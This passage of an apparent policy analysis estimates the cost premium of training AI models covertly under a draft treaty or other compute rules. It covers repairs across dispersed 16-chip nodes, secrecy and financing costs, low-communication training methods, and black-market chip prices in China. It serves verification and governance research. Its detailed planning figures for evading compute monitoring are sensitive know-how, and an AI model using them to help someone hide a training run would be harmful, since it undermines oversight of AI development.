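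A covert operator with 200 nodes would mainly care about failures that require a visit. There would be 8 of these a month at IBM's average rate and 35 at Meta's rate of hardware failures. Some of the hardware failures Meta counted would not need a visit, so 35 is probably too high.

### What slow repair does to utilization

Only three interruptions in the 54 days needed significant intervention from Meta's staff, and software handled the rest. More than 90 percent of the run's time was spent on useful training. In a large cluster, software can restart the job on healthy machines while a technician deals with the broken one. A 16-chip node has no other machines to switch to, so its chips may stand idle until someone arrives.

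The share of time that a node works is its average time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the average repair time. With 4,060 hours between hardware failures, a one-week repair leaves the node idle 4 percent of the time. The loss is far greater if all 200 nodes must wait for the broken one, because some node in the network fails every 20 hours. The table compares the two cases (own calculations).

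| Time until the node works again | Loss if the others continue | Loss if all 200 nodes wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.1% | 20% |
| 24 hours | 0.6% | 54% |
| 55 hours | 1.3% | 73% |
| 1 week | 4% | 89% |
| 30 days | 15% | 97% |

The last column rules out any dispersed run that needs every node at every step. Rahman describes methods that avoid this problem by combining results once enough nodes, for example 90 percent, have reported. With such a method, repairs that take two days to a week would add 1 to 4 percent to the cost of the run.

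The times of 5 and 55 hours come from *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced AI chips on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In March 2025, the operators needed an average of 55.5 hours to return a faulty machine to service, about half of it to detect the fault. By July they had automated most of the work and needed about 5 hours, and the share of chips available had risen from 86 to 98 percent. Both times assume a replacement machine is immediately available. The 14 percent loss in March is ten times the table's figure for a 55-hour repair, probably because new hardware fails more often and because replacements took time to arrive. A covert network built with unfamiliar chips could have the same problems.

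Repairs also take longer when nobody is on duty. At Lablup's cluster, the median manual recovery took 3.3 hours, but recoveries at night or on weekends took up to 53 hours. A repaired machine then needs testing before it rejoins a run, which takes 2 to 2.5 hours on the clusters in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Some faults slow a machine down without stopping it, and these can be harder to find. One IBM job on 768 chips suddenly ran almost three times slower because a single server had a faulty power component. Lablup's cluster had a storage bottleneck that appeared only when about 60 machines worked together. Five organizations, including Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage supplier, diagnosed it jointly. A covert operator would have to solve such problems without telling its suppliers what the machines are doing.

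### Spares and technicians

Operators of large clusters keep some machines in reserve. Lablup's cluster had 3 spare servers out of 63, *SIGMA* describes users holding back about 5 percent of capacity, and IBM keeps about 10 percent. These shares are small because any spare can replace any broken machine in the building. A 16-chip node has only two eight-chip servers, so keeping a spare on site would increase its hardware by half and bring it to 24 chips, over the treaty's cap of 16. A dispersed network therefore has to keep its spares elsewhere, and a node with a broken server is idle until a replacement arrives.

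Getting replacements could be a bigger problem. In most of IBM's server crashes, the vendor had to fix or replace the machine. An operator that can't return hardware to the vendor loses it for good. At IBM's average rate of 2 percent a month, and without spares, the network would do 3 percent less computing over a 90-day run and 21 percent less over two years (own calculation). Such losses are manageable in short runs but would be hard to absorb in the two-year runs in Rahman's scenarios.

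Staff costs depend on whether technicians live near the machines or travel to them. The next table assumes that a technician costs $100,000 a year and that covering one post around the clock takes five people. The percentages compare staff costs with the $45 million yearly cost of the 3,200 chips (own calculations).

| Arrangement | Technicians | Cost per year | Compared with computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
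| One site, staffed around the clock | 5 | $0.5 million | 1% |
| Four sites, staffed around the clock | 20 | $2 million | 4% |
| 200 nodes, traveling team | 10 | $1 million | 2% |
| 200 nodes, one technician each | 200 | $20 million | 44% |

Ten traveling technicians could handle 35 visits a month even if each visit took several days, so a secret project would not need to station one at every node. Most of the cost of using a traveling team comes from chips sitting idle while a technician is on the way. Hiring more people would shorten the wait, but everyone who services the machines is a possible informant. Doubling the pay of ten technicians to keep them loyal would add another 2 percent to the cost.

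### What a year's delay costs

Building in secret will probably take longer, since the developer has fewer contractors to choose from and may have to collect its chips in small lots. For a lawful site, Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that time matters more than any other outside factor they examined. Their 100-megawatt American data center would lose $353 million in value if it opened six months late, $543 million (a little over 5 percent) if a year late, and $877 million if eighteen months late.

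The model assumes that a large cloud company builds the site with its own money. The company initially earns $10 per hour for each Nvidia GB200 chip, keeps the chips busy 70 percent of the time and replaces them every four years. The site operates for twelve years, after which the model values it at eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The model discounts future cash flows by about 6 percent a year, after inflation.

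At full capacity the site takes in nearly $200 million a month, so a year of revenue is worth more than four times the loss from a one-year delay. The loss is smaller because the company still earns the money later and also pays for the chips later. At a discount rate of 6 percent, postponing something worth $10 billion by a year costs $566 million (own calculation), which is close to the published figure. The published estimate is therefore roughly the discount rate applied to the value of the whole project.

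The dollar amount is a poor guide to a hidden project. Scaled down to the 3,200 chips in the example, it would be about $23 million, twice the cost of the 90-day run (own calculation). It is so high because it covers more than a decade of selling computing power, while a covert site can't sell openly and may exist for only a single run. The assumed revenue, about $24 million per megawatt per year, is also near the top of the range in the contracts that Modo Energy lists, which runs from $9.7 million to $25 million. At $9.7 million, revenue is only slightly above Epoch AI's figure for annual costs, $8.5 million, so a company that hasn't yet bought its chips would lose little by starting late.

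The percentage is more useful for a firm that wants to profit from the finished model, since its income also arrives a year late. But a risky secret project should have a discount rate well above 6 percent. At 15 percent, a one-year delay reduces the project's value by 13 percent (own calculation). A state that wants a military or intelligence capability may have no revenue to discount. It still pays for idle equipment, and it may also fall behind a rival, a loss that a cost model based on the rental price of chips can't measure.

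### Chips that age in storage

Chips lose value while they sit idle, because newer ones offer more computing power for the same money. Rahman estimates that computing power per dollar currently grows by a factor of 1.37 per year. A developer that buys its chips a year before it can use them therefore pays 37 percent more than a declared developer that buys the same computing power when its run begins. Servers make up 60 percent of the cost of a run, so this adds 22 percent to the total. If the developer buys its chips steadily over the year, they sit idle for six months on average, and the total rises by 10 percent instead. Interest at 6 percent on the idle hardware adds another 2 percent (own calculations).

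Under a treaty that restricts AI research and chip development, hardware would improve more slowly, and Rahman assumes a rate of 6 percent a year. Collecting chips over a year then adds only about 2 percent to the cost for ageing and 2 percent for interest.

Delay also deters an evader much less under a strict treaty than in today's market, because the treaty slows down its competitors. If hardware and software keep improving and budgets keep growing, a developer that trains for too long will be overtaken by one that starts later with better technology. Rahman calculates that runs longer than about four and a half months aren't worthwhile at today's rates of progress. Under the treaty, the limit rises to 740 days, or about two years.

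### What secrecy costs elsewhere

Governments already pay extra for buildings in which they can keep secrets. American agencies and their contractors handle the most sensitive intelligence in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), rooms that must meet strict rules on construction, access and alarms. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012, since expired) gives factors for estimating their cost. In its example for the United States, a 7,500-square-foot SCIF costs 80 percent more to build than ordinary office space, and supervising the project's security adds another 90 percent of the office price, bringing the total to 2.7 times the ordinary cost. Other combinations of the factors give 2.5 to 4.2 times within the United States (own calculation), with small and electromagnetically shielded rooms costing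 the most. The example for a friendly foreign country comes to 4.1 times.

More recent prices are similar. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives about $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* gives $350 to $1,000.

These rules may also come to apply to AI. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposal for protecting AI systems against the most capable attackers, takes its building requirements from the SCIF rules. We shouldn't multiply the cost of a data center by 2.7, because the Army's factors apply to offices that cost about $250 per square foot, and most of the money in a data center goes into electrical and cooling equipment. If the 3,200 chips need 20,000 square feet (an assumption) and secrecy adds $500 to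 $1,000 per square foot, the extra construction costs $10 million to $20 million. This is 18 to 35 percent of the cost of the building and adds 4 to 7 percent to the cost of the run (own calculation).

Even this comparison is loose, because a SCIF protects what happens inside it, but its owner doesn't have to hide its existence from the authorities. A covert developer could do without soundproof walls, but it would have to find builders and suppliers who keep quiet, and it couldn't recruit them from people with government clearances. Strict security also makes a site harder to run. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites for running finished models under the highest level of protection, and lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access among their drawbacks. At a training site, restricted access would also slow repairs.

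### Borrowing without stating the purpose

The cost of capital matters more than any of these building costs, because most of the money goes into equipment that the developer has to pay for in advance. A lender that hesitates to finance a power plant for an undisclosed purpose will also hesitate to finance chips, and has to allow for the risk that the authorities seize the collateral. We assume that such a lender charges 10 to 15 percent, instead of the 6 percent in the Carnegie model. If servers and networking are paid off over five years and buildings over twenty, the training run then costs 15 to 35 percent more (own calculation).

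Higher interest is potentially the largest cost apart from chip ageing and lost training efficiency, but many evaders could avoid it. The chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $100 million, which a large technology company can pay from its own cash and a state from its budget. The higher interest would mainly affect smaller firms that depend on outside investors. At 10^26 FLOP the chips cost about $1 billion, and far fewer firms could pay for them without a lender.

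## Training over slow connections between sites

Training across many sites is also less efficient, because the chips have to exchange results over connections far slower than the cables inside a data center. The cost estimates in Rahman's study imply that hardware for a network of 16-chip nodes costs about 1.3 times as much as hardware for a single cluster for a run of 10^24 FLOP, 3 times as much for 10^25 and 38 times as much for 10^26. A few large sites with fast links would lose very little efficiency, even if they were a thousand kilometers apart.

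### Why training normally needs fast links

Developers usually split a large training run by data. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would reduce the error on that text. The groups average their gradients before each update so the copies stay identical. A gradient contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, and a large run repeats the exchange hundreds of thousands of times.

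A model that doesn't fit on one machine creates a second kind of traffic. One machine holds the first layers, the next holds the following layers, and they pass intermediate results (activations) back and forth for every small portion of text. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts link speeds at hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. An internet connection of a few hundred megabits per second is about a thousand times slower than the links between servers.

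Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over household internet connections. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single exchange of gradients would take eight days. Training requires about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

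### Averaging less often

Low-communication training reduces the traffic by letting the copies drift apart for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site starts from the same parameters θ and trains its own copy on its own data for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones, and the sites average these differences over all M copies:

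Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ M

A second optimizer treats Δ, the average of the sites' parameter changes, as one large gradient and uses it to update the shared parameters θ. The optimizer uses momentum, so each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Every site then receives the new θ and resumes training from it. Exchanging results once every H steps, rather than after every step, cuts total traffic by a factor of H.

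Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B across multiple sites. With ordinary training, the sites need a connection of 126.5 gigabits per second for the chips to spend half their time computing. With 100 local steps between exchanges, 2 gigabits per second is enough.

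Later methods save more. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips don't have to stop for each exchange. In other methods, each site compresses its update by sending only the largest changes, rounded to a few possible values, and adds the remainder to its next update. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) shrank each update more than 146-fold this way in *Covenant-72B*.

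### What each additional copy costs

The savings can reduce the model's quality, because the average of several separately trained models can be worse than any one of them. Rahman compares this to two hikers descending parallel valleys, where the point halfway between them is on the hill between the valleys.

Charles and colleagues measured this penalty by training models of different sizes with up to eight copies of each. They compared the loss, which is the model's prediction error on new text, with the loss from an ordinary run on the same amount of data. Even small differences matter because loss falls very slowly as models grow. In their results, it is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power of −0.095. If the training data grows in step with the model, a 1 percent higher loss is equivalent to wasting about a fifth of the computation. The table converts the measured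 gaps on that basis (own calculations).

| Parameters | Higher loss, 4 copies | Higher loss, 8 copies | Computing needed, 4 copies | Computing needed, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 1.5% | 3.1% | 1.4x | 1.9x |
| 335 million | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.2x | 1.5x |
| 2.4 billion | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.06x | 1.25x |
| 10 billion | 0.3% | Not tested | 1.06x | Not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models get larger, which is the main reason to expect the method to work at the frontier. With two copies, DiLoCo slightly outperformed ordinary training at 10 billion parameters. But with four copies, the penalty was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest models instead of tuning them, which may explain why the penalty stopped shrinking. Extrapolating to hundreds of billions of parameters still requires assuming that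 it will start shrinking again.

We know less about large numbers of copies. Epoch AI estimates from the same data that eight copies need 1.5 times as much computing as one. It extends the trend to 6 times for 10,000 copies, a figure it calls naive. Better averaging might reduce the penalty considerably. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tests a different way of combining up to 128 copies of a model with 178 million parameters. With 128 copies, this method's loss was 5.8 percent lower than DiLoCo's, which by the same conversion is equivalent to using about 3.5 times as much computing (own calculation). The relative gain will probably be smaller for larger models.

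### What actual runs have achieved

The most carefully controlled evidence comes from Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which compared two models with 5 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other on eight groups of chips that never wait for one another. The ordinary model averaged 70.1 on text tests and the other averaged 69.8, and their scores on image tests were equally close. Models of up to 9 billion parameters gave similar results. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method also matched the quality of single-site training for a model with 12 billion parameters trained across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. However, results from eight well-equipped groups may not hold for hundreds of small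 nodes.

Covenant-72B is closer to the small-node case. Volunteers trained this 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, and the organizers expected each to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100e (own calculation), slightly more than the draft treaty would allow in an unmonitored group. The chips trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The figure was 82 percent for INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with a much smaller model.

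Lidin and colleagues compare the result with Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained centrally on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on a broad knowledge test, against 65.6 percent for Meta's model, but did worse on several tests of common sense. This shows that the method works at 72 billion parameters, but not how much the slow connections reduced performance. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues think differences in data and training recipes explain most of the gaps. Better data could just as well have offset a loss from infrequent averaging.

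The run took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the level at which the draft treaty prohibits training and a twentieth of the EU threshold. A later project had many more participants but used less computation. Avraham and colleagues reported in July 2026 that 330 nodes, mostly with consumer graphics cards, had trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. The training took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP (own calculation). Each node held only one part of the model, so activations had to travel between nodes over the internet. Per unit of computing capacity, the network processed 63 percent as many tokens as a centralized cluster of H100s, so it needed about 1.6 times the capacity for the same work.

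Training across sites can still produce a much worse model, even when the chips stay busy. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained on three supercomputers that exchanged results every 1,000 steps. Communication added only 6 percent to the running time, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a centralized run. Its loss was thus 6 percent higher (own calculation), several times the gap Charles and colleagues found with four copies of a model that size or larger.

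*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training across several clusters from training that depends on community contributions. Covenant-72B and Agora are of the second kind, and need checks on work done by strangers who come and go. A covert developer would own all its hardware and could skip those checks, so it might train somewhat more efficiently.

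### Rahman's model of the losses

Since nobody has trained a frontier model on hundreds of small nodes, its cost has to come from a model of the losses. Rahman's simulator starts with the operations the chips perform and multiplies them by an efficiency factor, η, to get the amount of computation that a single cluster would need for the same training. The factor is a product:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

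A further factor, χ, accounts for a model being too small for the amount of data it trains on. Multiplying by χ as well adjusts the result for model quality.

| Factor | Cause of the loss | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Infrequent averaging | 0.90–0.98 |
| η_comp | Compressed updates | 0.99 |
| η_rep | Copies that diverge | 0.15–0.90 |
| η_act | Compressed activations, if several nodes share one copy | 1 if no copy is split |
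| χ | Badly proportioned model | 0.21–0.98 |

For a run of 10^25 FLOP, η is 0.37. Infrequent averaging lowers it by about 6 percent and compression by 1 percent, which leaves a factor of about 0.40 for diverging copies (own calculation). Almost all the loss therefore comes from having 34 copies, and faster or better compression would barely reduce it unless it also allowed fewer copies or more frequent averaging.

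The loss from poor proportions arises because a small node has little memory and can hold only a fairly small model. A developer with a lot of computing power must then train that model on far more data than is efficient. Charles and colleagues use the common rule that about 20 tokens per parameter is efficient. In Rahman's case for 10^25 FLOP, the model trains on 7 times the efficient amount of data, and χ is 0.63. At 10^26 FLOP, it trains on 51 times the efficient amount, and χ is 0.21.

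### A premium curve

Rahman gives the lowest hardware cost the simulator found for each of seven sizes of training run, assuming nodes of at most 16 H100e, a connection of 100 megabits per second and about two years of training. Four of the sizes are named after models: DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B.

To express these costs as premiums, we compare them with what the same amount of computation would cost without the losses. The smallest case costs $1.6 million and reaches 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP with an efficiency of 0.80, so its chips perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. The hardware therefore costs about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP before losses. Dividing each run's cost per 10^24 FLOP by this baseline gives its premium. The last three columns are this report's own calculations.

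| Size of run | FLOP | Hardware cost | Premium implied by η alone | Premium from hardware cost | Premium for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty prohibition | 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3x | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million | 1.7x | 1.9x | 1.9x |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | $31 million | 2.7x | 3x | 5x |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $91 million | 3.9x | 4x | 12x |
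| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | $441 million | 6.6x | 12x | 37x |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion | 2.4x | 35x | 120x |
| California threshold | 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.5x | 38x | 180x |

The premium for dispersed training depends on the scale of the training run. It rises from 1.3x at 10^24 FLOP to 3x at 10^25 FLOP and 4x at the scale of GPT-4, then much more steeply to 35x at the scale of GPT-5. The 3x figure agrees with the only ratio Rahman states directly, but the rest of the curve is less certain.

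The efficiency factor η is misleading on its own for the largest runs, because it counts only the operations the chips perform, not the time they sit idle. It is higher at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^25, which suggests a lower premium, yet the hardware costs 38 times the baseline. At 10^26 FLOP, the nodes work in pairs that share one copy of the model, and the connection can't carry the activations fast enough to keep the chips busy. Utilization is about 3 percent, compared with 40 percent in the smaller runs (own calculation, dividing the operations performed by what the chips could do in two years). At the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, the chips aren't idle, but the cheapest solution uses an older type of chip that costs nearly twice as much per operation.

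The cost premium compares equally good models, so the last column comes closest to measuring it. A single cluster could match the $3.8 billion network's model with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the $31 million network's model with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Spending over 120 times as much therefore produces a model that a single cluster could match with only about three times as much computing. An evader who cared about the model's abilities would stop far below 10^26 FLOP.

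Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh when the imbalance is modest, because developers often deliberately choose smaller models, which cost more to train to a given quality but less to run. At 10^25 FLOP, a fair premium is probably between 3x and 5x. At 10^26, the imbalance is so large that this argument hardly changes the result.

Legal thresholds apply to all operations, useful or not. The run listed at 10^25 useful FLOP performs about 2.7 × 10^25 in total, so a dispersed run can cross a threshold that a centralized run producing the same model would not.

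### How far the curve can be trusted

The figures cover only the purchase price of the hardware, but a network with three times as many chips also needs more rooms, power and repairs. Both sides of the ratio are also based on buying chips and using them for two years, although a developer working openly can rent a cluster for three months.

As a rough check, $31 million is 2.8 times the earlier estimate of $11 million for the computing in a declared run of 10^25 FLOP. The agreement is partly luck. The $11 million includes buildings and electricity, which should make the covert run look cheaper by comparison. It also assumes 16-bit arithmetic, while Rahman's chips use 8-bit arithmetic in this case and so do twice as many operations per second.

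The cost depends heavily on the assumption of a two-year run, which is Rahman's time limit under the draft treaty. A 90-day run needs about eight times as many chips at once, which means more copies and lower efficiency. Interpolating between Rahman's cases suggests that 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take roughly 700 nodes instead of 34, at a premium of about 7x (own calculation). This estimate is crude because the cases also differ in chips and model size, but training faster in secret clearly costs more.

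The result is just as sensitive to connection speed. Rahman calculates that the hardware needed to reach 10^25 FLOP would cost $13 million at ten times the assumed speed and $2.8 billion at a tenth of it. Against the same baseline, the premium would be 1.3x at the faster speed and about 280x at the slower one. Signal delay makes no significant difference, because transmitting an update takes far longer than the signal takes to travel between sites.

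The simulator also relies on extrapolation. Its main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and Rahman extends them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B supports the simulator's estimates at 72 billion parameters, but not for large numbers of copies. The assumptions about split models are especially uncertain. With pessimistic values for eight-way splits, the quality-adjusted computation of a 2,000-node network falls by 49 percent.

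Several assumptions favor the evader. The run at 10^26 FLOP would process about 235 trillion tokens (own calculation), 15 times as many as Llama 3.1-405B was trained on, and Rahman assumes that none are repeated. No one has assembled that much good text from the open web. The costs also reflect the draft treaty's original limit on computing power per site. An additional limit on memory would nearly double the cost of training frontier-scale models, according to *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) from MIRI, where Rahman works.

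Other evidence suggests a lower premium. On Epoch AI's trend, 625 copies would need about 3.5 times as much computing as one (own calculation), while Rahman's efficiency factor for 625 nodes implies 6.6 times as much. Rahman describes the extrapolations as typically pessimistic, and one has already proved so. Before Covenant-72B, the simulator assumed that developers could compress updates 16-fold, but Rahman has since raised this to 150-fold.

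The steep part of the curve seems the most likely to come down. It depends on chips waiting for activations. Avraham and colleagues compressed the activations about a hundredfold and still reached 63 percent of centralized efficiency. Epoch AI also explains that splitting a model becomes easier as it grows wider, because computation increases with the square of the width, while traffic increases only in proportion to the width. Avraham and colleagues' model was about 20 times smaller than the one in Rahman's largest case, so their result isn't conclusive, but 38x looks more like an upper estimate than a central one.

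Pre-training is also the hardest phase to spread across sites. Reinforcement learning is easier because most of the work is generating trial answers, which separate machines can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part in this phase of the INTELLECT-2 project, for a model with 32 billion parameters. If reinforcement learning took half of a developer's computing and cost nothing extra to spread out, tripling the cost of pre-training would double the cost of the whole model (own calculation).

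Lawful developers also have reasons to improve methods for training across sites. Google wants training that survives hardware failures, and *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) considers distributed training as a way around Europe's shortage of large sites with enough power. A covert developer can use any methods published for these purposes, so the extra cost of training in secret will probably fall even if no one sets out to help evaders.

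### Large sites far apart

The distance between sites adds little to the cost of training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, examines a hypothetical run on 23 sites in the eastern United States with a total capacity of 10 gigawatts. The sites are next to power plants with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity and are connected in a ring by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber-optic cable. The run would take about 100 days and 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

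The design uses ordinary training, in which all the sites average their gradients at every step. Each step takes about 5 seconds of computing. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchange, the run would take at most 5 percent longer. The cable would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers and an even smaller share if the cost of the chips is included.

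The premium for separating these sites is thus about 1.05x, compared with 38x for a much smaller run on 16-chip nodes. There are only 23 sites, each large enough to hold the whole model and to justify its own cable. The small nodes are expensive because there are thousands of them, each with little memory and a slow connection. But a covert developer couldn't simply copy the large design. Epoch AI notes that the cable would need permits in several states, and sites of 300 megawatts are among the easiest to find from satellite images.

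A few medium sites fall between these extremes. Suppose four sites with 800 chips each train a model of 10^25 FLOP and occasionally average their results. In tests by Charles and colleagues, four copies needed about 6 percent more computing, and the chips in the two internet runs spent 5 to 18 percent of their time on communication. Together these losses give a premium of 1.1x to 1.3x (own calculation) if each site can hold the whole model. The EU and California rules don't limit the size of a cluster, so a firm evading them would never need to accept a higher loss than this.

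## Buying chips that no registry records

Chips affect the premium more than anything else a developer buys, because servers make up about 60 percent of the cost of a declared run. A covert developer may have to pay a markup on them, depending on the rule it is evading. A firm evading the AI Act or SB 53 can buy or rent chips openly at the market price. Under the draft treaty, a developer that wanted thousands of chips outside monitored facilities would need sellers willing to break the treaty too.

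No market exists yet for chips kept off a registry, so the best available evidence on prices comes from China, where buyers obtain Nvidia chips that the United States bans companies from exporting there. These buyers are evading a trade ban rather than a limit on training. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so there is less need to hide the chips once they arrive.

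### Smugglers' costs and smugglers' prices

The first estimates of the markup were low. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), added up the wages, offices and shipping that a smuggling operation would need. Grunewald and Aird estimated an extra $4,700 per chip for small orders and $580 for bulk orders, or 14 percent and 1.6 percent of the price of a $35,000 H100. Most of the inputs were guesses, and the 95 percent interval for small orders ran from $93 to $410,000. The figures were also break-even costs, and they warned that smugglers could charge far more if Chinese demand exceeded supply.

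Epoch AI's study, published in April 2026, collects cases from indictments and news investigations, and suggests that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge. Two of its cases include both the server maker's price and the resale price, and a third includes only the resale price. The prices per chip and the markups are this report's own calculations.

| Order | Maker's price | Resale price | Maker's price per chip | Resale price per chip | Markup |
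|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips | $50 million | $103 million | $25,000 | $51,500 | 2.1x |
| 4,800 chips | $180 million | $230 million | $37,500 | $47,900 | 1.3x |
| 2,400 chips | Not given | $120 million | Not given | $50,000 | Not known |

The resale prices of the three orders are within 8 percent of one another, so there seems to have been a going rate of about $50,000 per chip. The large differences in markup come almost entirely from the assumed purchase prices. All three orders cost 1.5 to 1.7 times the $31,000 per H100 implied by the draft treaty's figures. That comparison is rough, because some prices cover a bare chip and others cover the chip's share of a complete server, which by Rahman's rule costs 1.64 times as much as the bare chip.

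### Prices in 2026

Prices have since risen much further. The table tracks dealers' quotes in China for Nvidia's B300 server, which contains eight chips of the newer Blackwell generation. *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (TechNews, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, and *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (快科技, 2026) covered the market in June. The business magazine Caijing investigated it in October in *倒卖B300* (财经杂志, 2026). The latest quotes come from *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) and *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of South China Morning Post reporting. The ratios are this report's own calculations, using 7 yuan to the dollar and Caijing's American factory price of $550,000.

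| Date | Quote for one B300 server | Ratio to US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About December 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.6 million) | 1.0x | TechNews |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million yuan ($0.8–1.0 million) | 1.4–1.8x | 财经杂志 |
| June | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2x | 快科技 |
| September | Over 15 million yuan ($2.1 million) | 3.9x | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October | Over 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) | 4.4x | 财经杂志 |
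| 9 November | $2.8 million | 5.1x | Downing |
| 26 November | Up to $3.4 million | 6.2x | Ferreira |
| 3 December | $3 million | 5.5x | 方 |

The American price is uncertain. The June report gives about $400,000, which would make that month's markup 2.8x. Ferreira puts the November markup at 5x to 6x.

American enforcement explains much of the increase. By June, the Commerce Department had said that companies headquartered in a restricted country need a license wherever their subsidiaries are registered. On 16 November, a new rule stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centers over the internet, and some of that demand moved to chips inside China. Renting a B300 there now costs nearly 10 percent more than in mid-November. In the United States, where chips are easier to get, the price fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19.

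Licensed exports have done little to relieve the shortage of the newest chips. Since January, the United States has allowed some sales of the H200, an older model. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reports a price of about $27,000 per chip for Chinese buyers, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on the American online market. The first shipments have reached ByteDance and Tencent, but most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which can't supply the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

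The highest quotes probably overstate what buyers pay. Caijing followed a broker who spent two months looking for B300 servers without closing a deal. One evening he joined 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where an owner of servers was supposedly staying, and everyone he asked was another middleman. Reports of supply also conflict. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) described thousands of B300s coming up for sale after the November rule. A week later, dealers in Shenzhen said that B300 servers were out of stock and that buyers had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s, which date from 2020.

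Rental prices are another reason for doubt. At $7.19 per chip-hour, a B300 server rented out around the clock earns about $500,000 a year. That income would cover a price of $550,000 in 13 months and a price of $3 million in about six years, before electricity and other running costs (own calculation). A buyer who pays $3 million must therefore expect much higher rents in China or need the machine urgently for its own work.

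Older chips have also become more expensive. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported in June that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled, to as much as $82,000. If such a server holds eight chips, it costs about $33,000 per H100e, compared with about $61,000 per H100e for a B300 server at that month's price (own calculation, counting a B300 as equal to a B200). A developer could therefore avoid part of the markup on new chips by buying old ones, but it would need more than three A100s to replace one H100, and these would draw nearly twice as much power for the same work.

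### What the markup adds to a run

The table applies the share rule to these markups. The last column assumes that the developer pays the markup on complete servers. If the developer pays it only on the bare chips, the added cost is a little over half as large (own calculations).

| Evidence | Price ratio | Added to the cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, bulk orders, 2023 | 1.02x | 1% |
| IAPS, small orders, 2023 | 1.14x | 8% |
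| Order of 4,800 chips | 1.3x | 17% |
| Epoch AI's range for resale | 1.5–2x | 30–60% |
| Order of 2,000 chips | 2.1x | 64% |
| Late 2026 quotes | 5–6x | 240–300% |

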